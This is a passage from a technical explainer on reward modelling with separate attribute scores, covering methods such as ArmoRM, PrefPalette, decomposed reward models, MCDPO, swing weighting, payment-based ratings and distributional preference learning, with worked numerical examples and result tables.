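All the scores are computed from the same internal representation of the answer, and only the last layer differs. The argument for training on ratings and comparisons together is that each kind of data improves this representation for the other. To predict ratings, the representation has to encode differences in correctness or coherence, whereas a model trained only on comparisons could use a shortcut instead. The comparisons train the model to distinguish good answers from bad ones on far more examples than the ratings cover.

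Zhang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, joint training gives both outputs a lower error than separate training when there is enough data. They also prove a link between the two outputs, where c and ε are constants:

average attribute score ≥ c × overall score − ε

If c and ε are both 1, an answer with an overall score of 3 has an average attribute score of at least 2, and one with an overall score of 2 has an average of at least 1. These are only lower bounds, so the second answer could still have the higher average. An answer with a good average can also have a very low score on one attribute. The proof assumes that the attribute ratings, taken together, tend to rise with whatever makes raters choose an answer. It therefore has little bearing on answers that do well on some attributes and badly on others, which is where separate scores would be most useful.

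The table shows accuracy on RewardBench for models trained on 40,000 comparisons, on HelpSteer2, or on both.

| Score tested | Language model | Trained alone | Trained jointly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | Gemma, 2 billion parameters | 64.2% | 71.0% |
| Average of the attribute scores | Gemma, 2 billion parameters | 55.8% | 65.4% |
| Average of the attribute scores | Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 66.0% | 79.9% |

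By design, each jointly trained model also used more data than the model it is compared with. A version with 8 billion parameters and a gating network matched ArmoRM's accuracy of 90.4% on the four main categories, with only 20,000 rated examples to ArmoRM's 585,000. A plain average is a crude way to combine the scores. Zhang and colleagues list verbosity among the attributes, and an average that includes it rewards wordy answers.

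They also used the reward models to train a chatbot and measured its quality with a larger reward model. With an ordinary reward model, quality rose and then fell while the reward kept rising, but with SMORM both kept rising. They tested ODIN, an earlier method that separates only length from quality, on unfamiliar prompts as well. Training the chatbot against ODIN's reward lowered its measured quality, which suggests that length wasn't the only attribute being exploited. The larger reward model had learned from comparisons of whole answers, so these tests wouldn't reveal exploitation of an attribute that people don't value but the larger model also rewards.

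### Scores trained on rewritten text

To avoid relying on correlated ratings, *PrefPalette* (Li, Sclar and colleagues, 2025) generates text in which the amount of each attribute is known. Nine of its 19 attributes concern style and manners, such as humour, formality and politeness. The other ten are values from a psychological theory, such as tradition and security.

Li and colleagues used a large language model to rewrite Reddit comments at five levels of each attribute, from very low to very high. Five versions of a comment give ten pairs, so 68,000 comments gave 680,000 pairs per attribute. They then trained a small model for each attribute to score the higher-level version above the lower one. They used the Bradley–Terry loss, but applied it to which comment has more of an attribute, such as humour, rather than which comment people prefer.

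On unseen rewrites, these small models were right at least 98.4% of the time. The rewrites may have made the task too easy. In the paper's example for supportiveness, the neutral version has 18 words, while the most supportive one has 49 and includes exclamation marks, slang and a word in capitals. A model could rank the two correctly by enthusiasm or length, and the test doesn't include real comments that are supportive but calm.

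The second stage predicts which of two real comments received more net upvotes in a given community. An attention mechanism, which plays the same role as ArmoRM's gating network, weights the 19 attributes for each comment and combines the small models' internal representations. During training, the algorithm leaves out the attribute information more and more often, so the finished model can work without it.

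| Method | Average accuracy in 45 communities |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 57.9% |
| Bradley–Terry reward model | 80.9% |
| ValueScope, which also uses the time of posting | 83.7% |
| PrefPalette with attribute scores added to the text | 84.0% |
| PrefPalette | 84.9% |

The paper's headline improvement of 46.6% over GPT-4o is relative, and GPT-4o was not trained on these votes. Comparing results with and without the attributes is a better guide to their value. All 19 together added 1.2 points to the 83.7% accuracy achieved without them. They helped more in some communities, such as a humour community where the nine attributes of style and manners raised accuracy from 87.3% to 91.8%.

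Li and colleagues read the attention weights as a profile of each community. For instance, verbosity had the most influence in a history forum, where longer comments did get somewhat more votes (a correlation of 0.12). But attention weights are always positive, so a large weight on sarcasm could mean that a community strongly likes or strongly dislikes it.

### Scores extracted from comparisons alone

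Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, try to find the attributes without labels for them. To build their Decomposed Reward Models, they take a language model's embeddings of the chosen and rejected answers in each of 550,000 comparisons and subtract the rejected answer's embedding from the chosen answer's. Principal component analysis (PCA) then finds the direction along which these differences vary most, then the direction of greatest variation at right angles to the first, and so on. Each direction serves as a separate reward model, which scores an answer by how far its embedding lies along that direction.

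To adapt to a new user, the method calculates each direction's Bradley–Terry loss on a handful of the user's choices, then weights each direction in proportion to e^(−loss). A direction with a loss of 0.3 gets 1.8 times the weight of one with a loss of 0.9.

Luo and colleagues tested this on RewardBench and on RPR, a benchmark whose categories include humour and scientific rigour. They gave the method 15 comparisons from each RewardBench category and 5 from each RPR category. The results below are for a reward model built on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model.

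| Method | RewardBench | RPR |
|---|---|---|
| One trained score, no adaptation | 73.3% | 71.4% |
| 100 random directions, adapted | 78.7% | 84.8% |
| 100 principal components, adapted | 81.4% | 90.0% |

Random directions achieved about 70% of the improvement on both benchmarks, so most of the gain came from adapting to the examples rather than from PCA. With a larger model, Llama 3 8B, random directions gave little or no improvement, while the principal components raised accuracy on RPR from 84.4% to 93.1%.

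The method finds useful directions, but they need not correspond to attributes that people would recognise. In the running example, suppose that differences in correctness and in detail each have a variance of 1, and that their correlation is 0.63. The first principal component is then the sum of the two, with a variance of 1.63, and the second is correctness minus detail, with a variance of 0.37. PCA would return "correct and detailed" and "correct but brief" as the two basic preferences, though neither is a single attribute. Any positive correlation below 1 gives the same two directions.

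PCA also makes little use of the raters' choices. Swapping the chosen and rejected answers reverses the sign of their difference but doesn't change how much that difference adds to the variation around zero. If the method first subtracts the average difference, the choices affect the directions only through that average. The components therefore mostly describe how answers differ. The support for the method comes from its test results. Luo and colleagues also justify it with an approximate derivation that links PCA to Bradley–Terry training, but they assume that the differences average to zero. In that case, no direction would favour the chosen answers on average, and the Bradley–Terry fit would give every direction a weight of 0.

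Those results also show the mismatch with human categories, since the same direction was the most accurate of the 100 on humour (96.4%) and one of the two most accurate on user-friendliness (79.8%). Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't check which preference each direction represents.

### Checklists for each prompt

All of these methods apply one set of attributes to every prompt. A developer can instead write a checklist, often called a rubric, for each prompt and have a language model mark which items an answer satisfies. For a question about the safe dose of a painkiller, the checklist might give 3 points for the right maximum dose, 2 for a warning about liver disease and 1 for advice to ask a pharmacist. An answer with everything except the warning earns 4 points out of 6, a reward of 0.67.

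Style has less room to earn reward when items are specific than when they are vague. If an item requires a dose and the answer omits it, bold text won't satisfy the item, but a long answer is more likely to seem to satisfy a vague item such as "covers the main risks".

The checklist's author set the attribute weights by assigning points, and no rater's choice shows that the warning is worth two thirds as much as the dose. Estimating the weights from raters' choices would also take many comparisons. The item about liver disease applies to few other prompts, so almost all the evidence about its weight would have to come from answers to this one.

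### Image generators that learn a result for each attribute

When a person compares two images made from the same prompt, one may match the prompt better while the other is more beautiful. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment by Conditioning Reward Itself*, argue that a single label handles such pairs badly. If the person chooses the image that matches the prompt better, DPO trains the generator to make images like it more probable and images like the rejected one less probable. The rejected image was more beautiful, so this also pushes the generator away from beauty.

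Their method, MCDPO, tells the generator how the two images compare on each attribute. A list γ contains 1 for each attribute on which the chosen image wins, −1 where it loses and 0 for a tie. In place of the ordinary difference in reward, the training target is:

w₁γ₁d₁ + w₂γ₂d₂ + … + wₙγₙdₙ

Each d is the chosen image's score on an attribute minus the rejected image's score. Suppose both weights are 1, and the chosen image scores 2 higher on matching the prompt and 1 lower on beauty. The ordinary reward difference is 2 − 1 = 1. Setting γ to (1, −1) flips the sign of the beauty term, so the target is 2 + 1 = 3. The generator learns to produce this image when the instruction is "win on matching, lose on beauty". The algorithm also trains on the reverse case, where the signs in γ are flipped and the rejected image is the one to produce. After training, a user can ask for a win on both attributes.

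Each list contained the human choice and four entries from models that score beauty, agreement with the prompt or overall quality. Jang and colleagues trained a version of Stable Diffusion on 18% of a public dataset of a million pairs, and trained several alternatives on the same amount of data. The table shows how often each generator's images beat those of the original Stable Diffusion, averaged over six automatic measures.

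| Training data | DPO | MCDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | 67% | 81% |
| Only pairs without conflicts between attributes | 79% | |
| Only pairs with conflicts | 59% | 77% |

Much of the gain comes from the extra labels. DPO on random pairs uses only the human choice. Removing the conflicting pairs, which requires the other four labels too, brings DPO within about 2 points of MCDPO. Four of the six measures are also the models that supplied those labels. On the other two, MCDPO still beat DPO on random pairs, by 20 and 9 points. The clearest result is in the bottom row, where MCDPO learned a lot from conflicting pairs and ordinary DPO learned little.

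Conflicting pairs are valid data, though, because only they show how much beauty a person would give up for a better match. In a large, varied dataset, the generator would still learn from other pairs that people like beauty. Jang and colleagues also report that after DPO, the generator's implied reward agreed with the beauty score on 35% of the pairs where beauty and the human choice conflict. A generator that had learned people's choices perfectly would score 0%, because in each of these pairs the person chose the option with the lower beauty score.

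### Whether the scores are really separate

ArmoRM's 19 scores may measure fewer than 19 separate attributes, because its loss only trains each score to predict its own rating, using anything in the answer that helps. Suppose that ratings of politeness and correctness have a correlation of 0.6, and that the model can detect correctness but not politeness. If both ratings are standardized, the squared error for politeness is lowest when the politeness score is 0.6 times the correctness rating. This score would predict unseen politeness ratings moderately well, but only through their correlation with correctness.

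Overlapping scores also make the weights unreliable, just as correlated attributes do. A developer who sees weights of 0.9 on helpfulness and 0.1 on correctness could conclude that the reward depends mostly on helpfulness, when swapping the two weights would have fitted almost equally well.

Predicting ratings from the same source doesn't reveal the overlap, but two other tests would. One is to compare controlled pairs of answers that differ only in politeness, and check that the politeness score changes while the correctness score doesn't. The other is to test each score only on pairs where two attributes conflict. A politeness score that merely copies correctness will be wrong on every pair where the less correct answer is more polite.

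MCDPO allows something close to the first test, because a user can ask for a win on one attribute at a time. When Jang and colleagues asked only for beauty, the images beat the original generator's on beauty 95.8% of the time, but their win rate on agreement with the prompt was 49.3%, down from 57.6% when they asked for every attribute. When they asked only for agreement with the prompt, the images won more often on beauty (76.5%) than on agreement (59.0%).

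PrefPalette's tests show that the humour model recognises more humour in rewritten comments, but not whether it also responds to sarcasm. For Decomposed Reward Models, Luo and colleagues compared the weights the method gave its directions in different categories. The weights for storytelling and humour had a correlation of 0.87, so the method uses largely the same directions for both.

Forcing scores to be uncorrelated also doesn't guarantee that each one measures a single attribute. ArmoRM's adjusted scores have no correlation with verbosity in UltraFeedback, but the correlation can return in other data, including the answers of a chatbot trained on the reward. PCA's directions are always at right angles, even when each one mixes several attributes.

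Overlap between the scores does little harm while the total reward is right, but it causes trouble when a developer relies on the separate scores to change the reward. Suppose that each unit of length adds 1 to the verbosity score and 0.6 to the helpfulness score, and both scores have a weight of 1. If the developer sets the weight on verbosity to zero to remove the reward for length, each extra unit still adds 0.6 to the total reward.

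## Combining attribute judgements into one reward

Even if every attribute score measured exactly one attribute, a developer would still have to combine the scores into a single reward. That requires knowing how large a gain on one attribute makes up for a given loss on another. Attribute-level comparisons don't provide this information, because they show which outcome is better on an attribute but not how much that advantage matters relative to the other attributes.

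Suppose a rater gives correctness a weight of 2, and brevity and politeness a weight of 0.5 each. Answer A is correct, long and curt, while answer B is incorrect, brief and polite. B wins on two of the three attributes, so a developer who counts wins picks B. But A's reward is higher by 2 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1, so the rater picks A 73% of the time.

Another rater has a weight of only 0.8 on correctness and the same weights on the other two attributes. This rater gives the same three attribute-level answers but prefers B, and picks it 55% of the time. No formula that uses only those answers can give the correct overall preference for both raters.

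Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove a similar result about prompts. Suppose one chatbot gives the better answer to the first of two prompts, and another gives the better answer to the second. Two developers agree on which answers are better but disagree on which prompt matters more. They record identical choices but want different chatbots, so any method that uses only the choices will fail one of them. In the paper's illustration, one chatbot corrects a dangerous medical error, and the other improves the spelling and style of two less important answers.

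### What noisy answers reveal about size

The proof assumes that raters are perfectly consistent. Under the Bradley–Terry model, raters choose more consistently when the difference in reward is larger. A developer could therefore ask raters which of two answers they prefer on correctness or politeness, and estimate the difference in reward from how often they choose the better one.

This works only if the noise has the same scale for every question. Suppose the rater picks the answer that is better on attribute k with probability σ(sₖwₖ), where wₖ is the attribute's weight and sₖ is how reliably the rater judges it. Factual errors are harder to spot than rudeness, so sₖ might be 0.5 for correctness and 4 for politeness.

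| Attribute | True weight | Reliability (s) | Better answer chosen | Weight inferred if s is assumed to be 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 2 | 0.5 | 73% | 1 |
| Politeness | 0.5 | 4 | 88% | 2 |

The developer would conclude that politeness matters twice as much as correctness, when it actually matters a quarter as much. Peng and colleagues' attribute loss has no separate noise scale for each attribute, so only the overall choices can correct such an error.

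When the noise does have a common scale, comparisons can be as informative as numerical ratings. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) analyses a model in which every item has a true quality and each judgement has normally distributed noise of a fixed size. As the number of judgements grows, the worst-case error shrinks at the same rate for comparisons as for numerical ratings.

Whitfill and Slocum doubt that choice frequencies measure importance in practice. Nearly everyone would choose an answer without an obvious spelling error over the same answer with one, and accurate medical advice over dangerous advice. The Bradley–Terry model therefore gives both improvements about the same value. Whitfill and Slocum add that most datasets contain only one choice for each pair, so a developer can't measure a frequency. A reward model can partly overcome this by learning from similar pairs,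 but more data won't help to rank two improvements that everyone wants.

A developer can also fit the weights to overall choices, which depend on the exchange rates between attributes. But the correlation problem returns if, for example, correct answers in the data are usually also polite. The developer can at least use attribute-level judgements to find pairs in which the attributes conflict, then ask for overall choices on those pairs.

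### Trade-off questions and swing weights

Decision analysts, who help organisations choose between options such as sites for a power station, ask directly how much of one attribute people would give up to gain more of another. Keeney and Raiffa described several ways to do this in a standard 1976 work.

In a trade-off question, a rater says how much of one attribute would make up for a loss of another. For example, most bundled comparisons couldn't distinguish the rater with weights of 2 on completeness and 1 on conciseness from a rater with weights of 5 and 4. Suppose answer A has a completeness of 0.9 and a conciseness of 0.2, and answer B has a completeness of 0.6. The first rater would be asked how concise B would have to be for them to like both answers equally.

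- With weights of 2 and 1, B needs a conciseness of 0.8, because the 0.6 lost on completeness equals the 0.6 gained on conciseness.
- With weights of 5 and 4, B needs a conciseness of only 0.575, because both the loss and the gain are 1.5.

Raters can't picture a conciseness of 0.575, so a developer would have to write several increasingly concise versions of B and ask the rater to compare each with A. Near the point of indifference, the rater picks each answer about half the time, however noisy the rater is, as long as the noise doesn't favour either answer. The method therefore doesn't require a common noise scale.

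Swing weighting needs fewer questions. The rater imagines an answer that is as bad as possible on every attribute, such as one that is mostly wrong, covers a fifth of the question and has 1,000 words. The best answer might be fully correct, cover everything and have 200 words. The rater says which attribute they would most like to raise from its worst level to its best. That change, or swing, gets 100 points, and the rater scores the other swings in proportion.

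| Swing | Points | Weight | Weight if the longest answer has 600 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly wrong to fully correct | 100 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| A fifth of the question to all of it | 60 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Longest answer to 200 words | 40, or 20 for the shorter range | 0.20 | 0.11 |

The weights are the points divided by their total. In the last column, the range of lengths is half as wide, so the swing is worth half as much if every word cut has the same value. The weight on length falls from 0.20 to 0.11, though the rater's preferences haven't changed. "How important is brevity to you?" therefore has no definite answer, because it doesn't specify the range. A developer who asks it may get a general opinion about brevity that doesn't fit the answers in the data.

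Different methods of asking for weights tend to produce different weights, even when the methods rest on the same theory. The weights also change when an analyst splits one attribute into several. So a developer should check stated weights against real choices, especially choices between answers that are each better on a different attribute.

### Asking what an improvement is worth

Money provides a scale that applies to every attribute and every prompt. Whitfill and Slocum asked five people how much they would pay to replace the worse of two answers with the better one, for more than 25,000 pairs from hh-rlhf and Chatbot Arena. According to the raters, this took about 6% to 10% longer than just choosing. The researchers divided each person's amounts by their standard deviation, so that a generous rater wouldn't dominate. They then trained on this loss:

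loss = (r(better) − r(worse) − amount)²

One rater gave a high value of 6.34 to replacing an error message with a proper answer about data structures. In another pair, both answers explained the term "nuclear family" accurately, but one was more formal and informative. That improvement was valued at only 0.13.

In a small test, raters chose between two chatbots that differed on only three prompts, and also judged the answers to each prompt. A version of DPO trained on the amounts favoured the rater's preferred chatbot in 90% of cases, compared with 83% for ordinary DPO trained on the choices. The researchers then trained a 7-billion-parameter language model with each method.

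| Measure | Trained on choices | Trained on amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Produces the preferred answer | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by the amount people would pay | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, where the answers differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The model trained on amounts was less accurate on style but did better on pairs that people cared about. That is what the method should do, though the gains are modest. The paper describes the last row as almost 55% more wins, which is an increase of 2.1 percentage points.

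Whitfill and Slocum also argue that the amounts contradict the Bradley–Terry model because they don't follow a logistic distribution. This argument is weak because the model's logistic curve describes the noise in choices about one pair and doesn't restrict how rewards vary from pair to pair.

Nobody paid, and people may state amounts they wouldn't actually pay. The amounts also apply to whole answers, so they don't show which attribute the rater would be paying for. With controlled pairs, the same question would give exchange rates between attributes. If a rater would pay $2 to correct a factual error and 50 cents to remove some padding, the correction is worth four times as much to them.

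### When a weighted sum is wrong

All these methods assume that the reward is a sum with one term for each attribute. Decision analysts test this assumption by checking for preferential independence. A group of attributes is preferentially independent of the rest if a rater's preferences between outcomes that differ only in that group don't depend on the levels of the other attributes.

For example, a rater may prefer a correct, long answer to an incorrect, brief one when both are polite. If correctness and brevity are preferentially independent of politeness, the rater must have the same preference when both are rude. When three or more attributes matter and every group of them passes this test, a sum of separate scores can represent the rater's preferences, under some technical conditions. With only two attributes, the test isn't enough, because anyone who always wants more of both would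 pass it.

A sum can include attributes that improve an outcome only up to a point. The score for conciseness, for example, can rise to a best level and then fall. The difficulty arises when the best level depends on something else. In Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's example, the best level of conciseness differs between summaries and stories, and the reward depends on the squared distance from the best level for that kind of text.

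Suppose the reward falls by 4 times that squared distance, and the best level is 0.8 for summaries and 0.3 for stories. The reward is then 1 higher for a summary with a conciseness of 0.8 than for one with 0.3, and the reverse is true for stories. If a developer fits a single weight to equal numbers of both comparisons, the weight will be 0, as if the rater didn't care about conciseness, although the rater picks the better version 73% of the time for both kinds of text. A network that sets the weights for each prompt, like ArmoRM's, can allow for such differences.

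A prompt wouldn't matter if it only raised or lowered every answer's reward by the same amount, but Kobalczyk and van der Schaar think its effect is rarely so simple.

Attributes of the same answer can interact, too. Suppose a rater likes detail in a correct answer but finds it misleading in an incorrect one:

r = 2 × correctness − detail + 2 × correctness × detail

Suppose a correct answer is worth 3 if it is detailed and 2 if it is brief, while an incorrect answer is worth −1 if it is detailed and 0 if it is brief. If all four kinds are equally common, the best-fitting weighted sum without an interaction term gives detail a weight of 0, so the reward model scores a detailed incorrect answer no lower than a brief one. Adding a term for the interaction between correctness and detail solves the problem in this case, but ten attributes form 45 pairs, and estimating a term for every pair takes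 far more data.

A weighted sum also lets many small advantages make up for one serious fault. If correctness has a weight of 2, nine minor attributes with weights of 0.25 each can together outweigh it. If no other advantages should make up for a dangerous dose in medical advice, the developer needs a different rule, such as giving a very low reward to any answer below a minimum level of safety.

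### Why overall judgements are still needed

Overall choices remain valid when the list of attributes is incomplete or the attributes interact. They are the only evidence for preferences that don't decompose into attributes at all, like the one for footballs over basketballs. Peng and colleagues studied some departures from their assumptions but left a full analysis to future work.

Developers can also use overall choices to test the weighted sum, by training an unrestricted reward model on the same choices and comparing the accuracy of the two. Movva and colleagues' regression was less accurate than such a model, so its features or their sum missed something. Prolific's four attributes predicted the winner as well as a direct prediction did. Pairs in which attributes conflict are the most useful for this test.

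Raters still need to know what an overall judgement should cover. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues had people compare short clips of a vehicle that loses a point for each move, gains one for each coin and gains 50 for reaching a goal. They could judge a clip by the points collected in it or by how close the driving came to the best possible decisions, and the two standards sometimes favour different clips.

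People trained to use one standard followed it closely in their choices, but the training didn't always carry over to a new task, possibly because it tired them out. Rewording the question also had an effect, but only for some standards in some settings. A reward model that assumes one standard can therefore learn the wrong reward from people who use the other.

### Raters who want different things

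So far, each example has had one rater with one set of weights. Most datasets combine choices from many people, and the reward model's input usually doesn't include who made each choice. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the choices but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity, income or instructions.

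In their main example, a company trains a chatbot to advise American students on applying to college. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Suppose 80% of students lose 1 unit of value when an answer mentions the grant, and the other 20% gain 20 units. Mentioning it then adds an average of 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 20 = 3.2 units. But 80% of the choices favor the answer without the grant, so a Bradley–Terry reward model scores that answer 1.39 higher.

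Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with more than two answers, the reward model ranks them by Borda count rather than simply by majority rule. Borda count is a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others on average. The proof assumes unlimited data in which every pair is equally common, and a reward model that can give each answer any score.

Suppose three raters prefer a brief answer to a detailed one, and a detailed answer to a rambling one. Two other raters like the detailed answer best and the brief one least.

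| Answer | Against brief | Against detailed | Against rambling | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Detailed | 40% | | 100% | 70% |
| Rambling | 40% | 0% | | 20% |

The reward model ranks the detailed answer first, although most raters prefer the brief one. If the data had contained no rambling answers, the model would have ranked the brief answer first. The order of two answers therefore depends on which other answers the developer included in the data.

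Raters can also exploit the rule by misreporting their preferences. If the three who like brevity claim to prefer the rambling answer to the detailed one, the detailed answer's average falls to 40% and the brief answer wins, which gives them the chatbot they want.

The Borda count uses only how each person ranks the answers, not how strongly they prefer one to another. A student who gains 20 units from the answer that mentions the grant ranks it above the other answer, and would do the same if the gain were 1. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average value from such choices, even with unlimited data. The Borda ranking does match the ranking by average value if hidden context adds independent noise with the same distribution to every answer, which is plausible for careless mistakes but not for the grant. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that giving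 extreme preferences full weight could be dangerous.

### Predicting disagreement

Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy is to have the reward model predict a range of values for each answer instead of a single one. In one version, it predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each answer, and the loss for a choice of A over B is:

loss = −log Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which takes the place of the logistic function. Another version predicts a probability for each of several evenly spaced values.

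Both versions were tested on hh-rlhf, where some raters judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. When the first version was trained on helpfulness data alone, its predicted averages explained 89% of the variation in value. The share was 77% for harmlessness data alone and 53% for the combined data. The method thus detected the mix of two goals, though nobody had labelled them.

A developer can use the predicted range to score answers cautiously. Siththaranjan and colleagues, for example, gave each answer the score it had only a 1% predicted chance of falling below. They tested this on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

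| Reward model | Scores the harmful answer above the safe one | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, helpfulness data | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary, harmlessness data | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary, combined data | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Range of values, scored by the average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Range of values, scored cautiously | 13.4% | 66.2% |

(The last two rows are for the version with evenly spaced values.)

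All of the improvement comes from the cautious scoring, since the same model did worse than an ordinary one when scored by its average. Cautious scoring works well for harmful answers because they are good by one standard and very bad by the other. It would not help the low-income students. Most customers like an answer slightly less when it mentions the grant, so an answer that mentions it has a worse low-end value than one that doesn't.

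### When the rater's goal depends on the prompt

If the developer does record each rater's goal, the reward model can learn a separate reward for each goal. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested whether this is enough when the goal is correlated with the type of prompt. In hh-rlhf, the raters who judged harmlessness mostly saw prompts that invited harmful answers, while those who judged helpfulness mostly saw ordinary requests. The reward model had to predict what each group would choose on the other group's prompts.

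They used a version of the dataset to which Siththaranjan and colleagues had added synthetic choices for these mismatched cases. Each training set had 30,000 comparisons, and the share in which the prompt matched the rater's goal ranged from 50% to 100%. The researchers compared three small networks, all of which received the rater's goal:

- The basic network took the goal as an extra input.
- The second processed the text without knowing the goal, then used a separate output for each one.
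- The third also had adversarial training. An additional network tried to guess the goal from the internal representation of the text, and training adjusted the representation to make guessing harder. This discourages the model from relying on the type of prompt.

The table gives their accuracy on mismatched cases.

| Matching share in training | Basic network | Separate outputs | Separate outputs, adversarial training |
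|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |
| 70% | 58.4% | 60.6% | 62.3% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |

When prompt and goal always matched, every network scored below 55% on mismatched cases, and the more elaborate designs did slightly worse than the basic one. The adversarial network was the least accurate on mismatched cases but the most accurate on matched ones, at 68.4% compared with 64.1% for the basic network, so a developer who looked only at held-out accuracy would have chosen it.

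When 10% of the comparisons were mismatched, the adversarial network achieved about half the improvement it got with 50%. The basic network improved less at 50%, and achieved only about a fifth of that improvement at 10%. Better designs can therefore make better use of a small number of mismatched comparisons, but they can't make up for having none.

Real datasets rarely record a rater's goal. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest inferring it from stated reasons or from what the developer knows about the user.

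### Choosing the best of three

Pairwise choices don't show how one person's preferences are related, even when the data include every combination of prompt and goal. In *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) study a model in which the values people give to different answers follow a multivariate normal distribution. These values can be correlated, so that people who like one answer also tend to like another. They prove that pairwise choice probabilities never determine these correlations, but that the probabilities of choosing the best of three answers do.

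Two populations could each place the same average value on three answers, two of them detailed and similar and the third brief. In the first population, a person's values for the three answers are unrelated. In the second, each person values the two detailed answers almost equally.

| Choice | Unrelated values | Similar values for the detailed answers |
|---|---|---|
| Either answer in any pair | 50% | 50% |
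| Brief answer as the best of three | 33% | 50% |
| Each detailed answer as the best of three | 33% | 25% |

In the second population, half the people want detail and half want brevity. Both populations split evenly on every pair, however, so a developer with only pairwise choices would conclude that people have no preference. The best-of-three choices reveal the disagreement in the second population, because the people who want detail divide their votes between the two detailed answers.

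A ranking of three or more answers contains the same information, but developers lose it when they split the ranking into separate pairs, as is usual for the Bradley–Terry loss. Several pairwise choices by the same person can also reveal it, if the developer records who made them and the person's preferences stay the same. Neither rankings nor repeated choices can show how strongly one person feels compared with another, because multiplying all of a person's values by ten changes none of their choices. In the example of the students and the grant, the developer would still have to decide how much a large benefit to a few people should count.

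Using a separate reward model for each person avoids combining their preferences, but it can create another inequality. Kim and Choi (2026) point out in *To Go Far, Go Together* that some people's reward models are much harder to train an AI system on than others', even when they are accurate. They used simulated robots and scripted users who wanted different speeds, heights or energy use. Their method trains robots first for users whose rewards are easier to optimise, then uses those robots as starting points for the harder ones. With 12 users who cared about speed and height, average satisfaction rose from 0.18 with ordinary training to 0.33. Each person's reward model also has less data for separating correlated attributes, because it learns only from that person's choices unless it can use evidence from other people.
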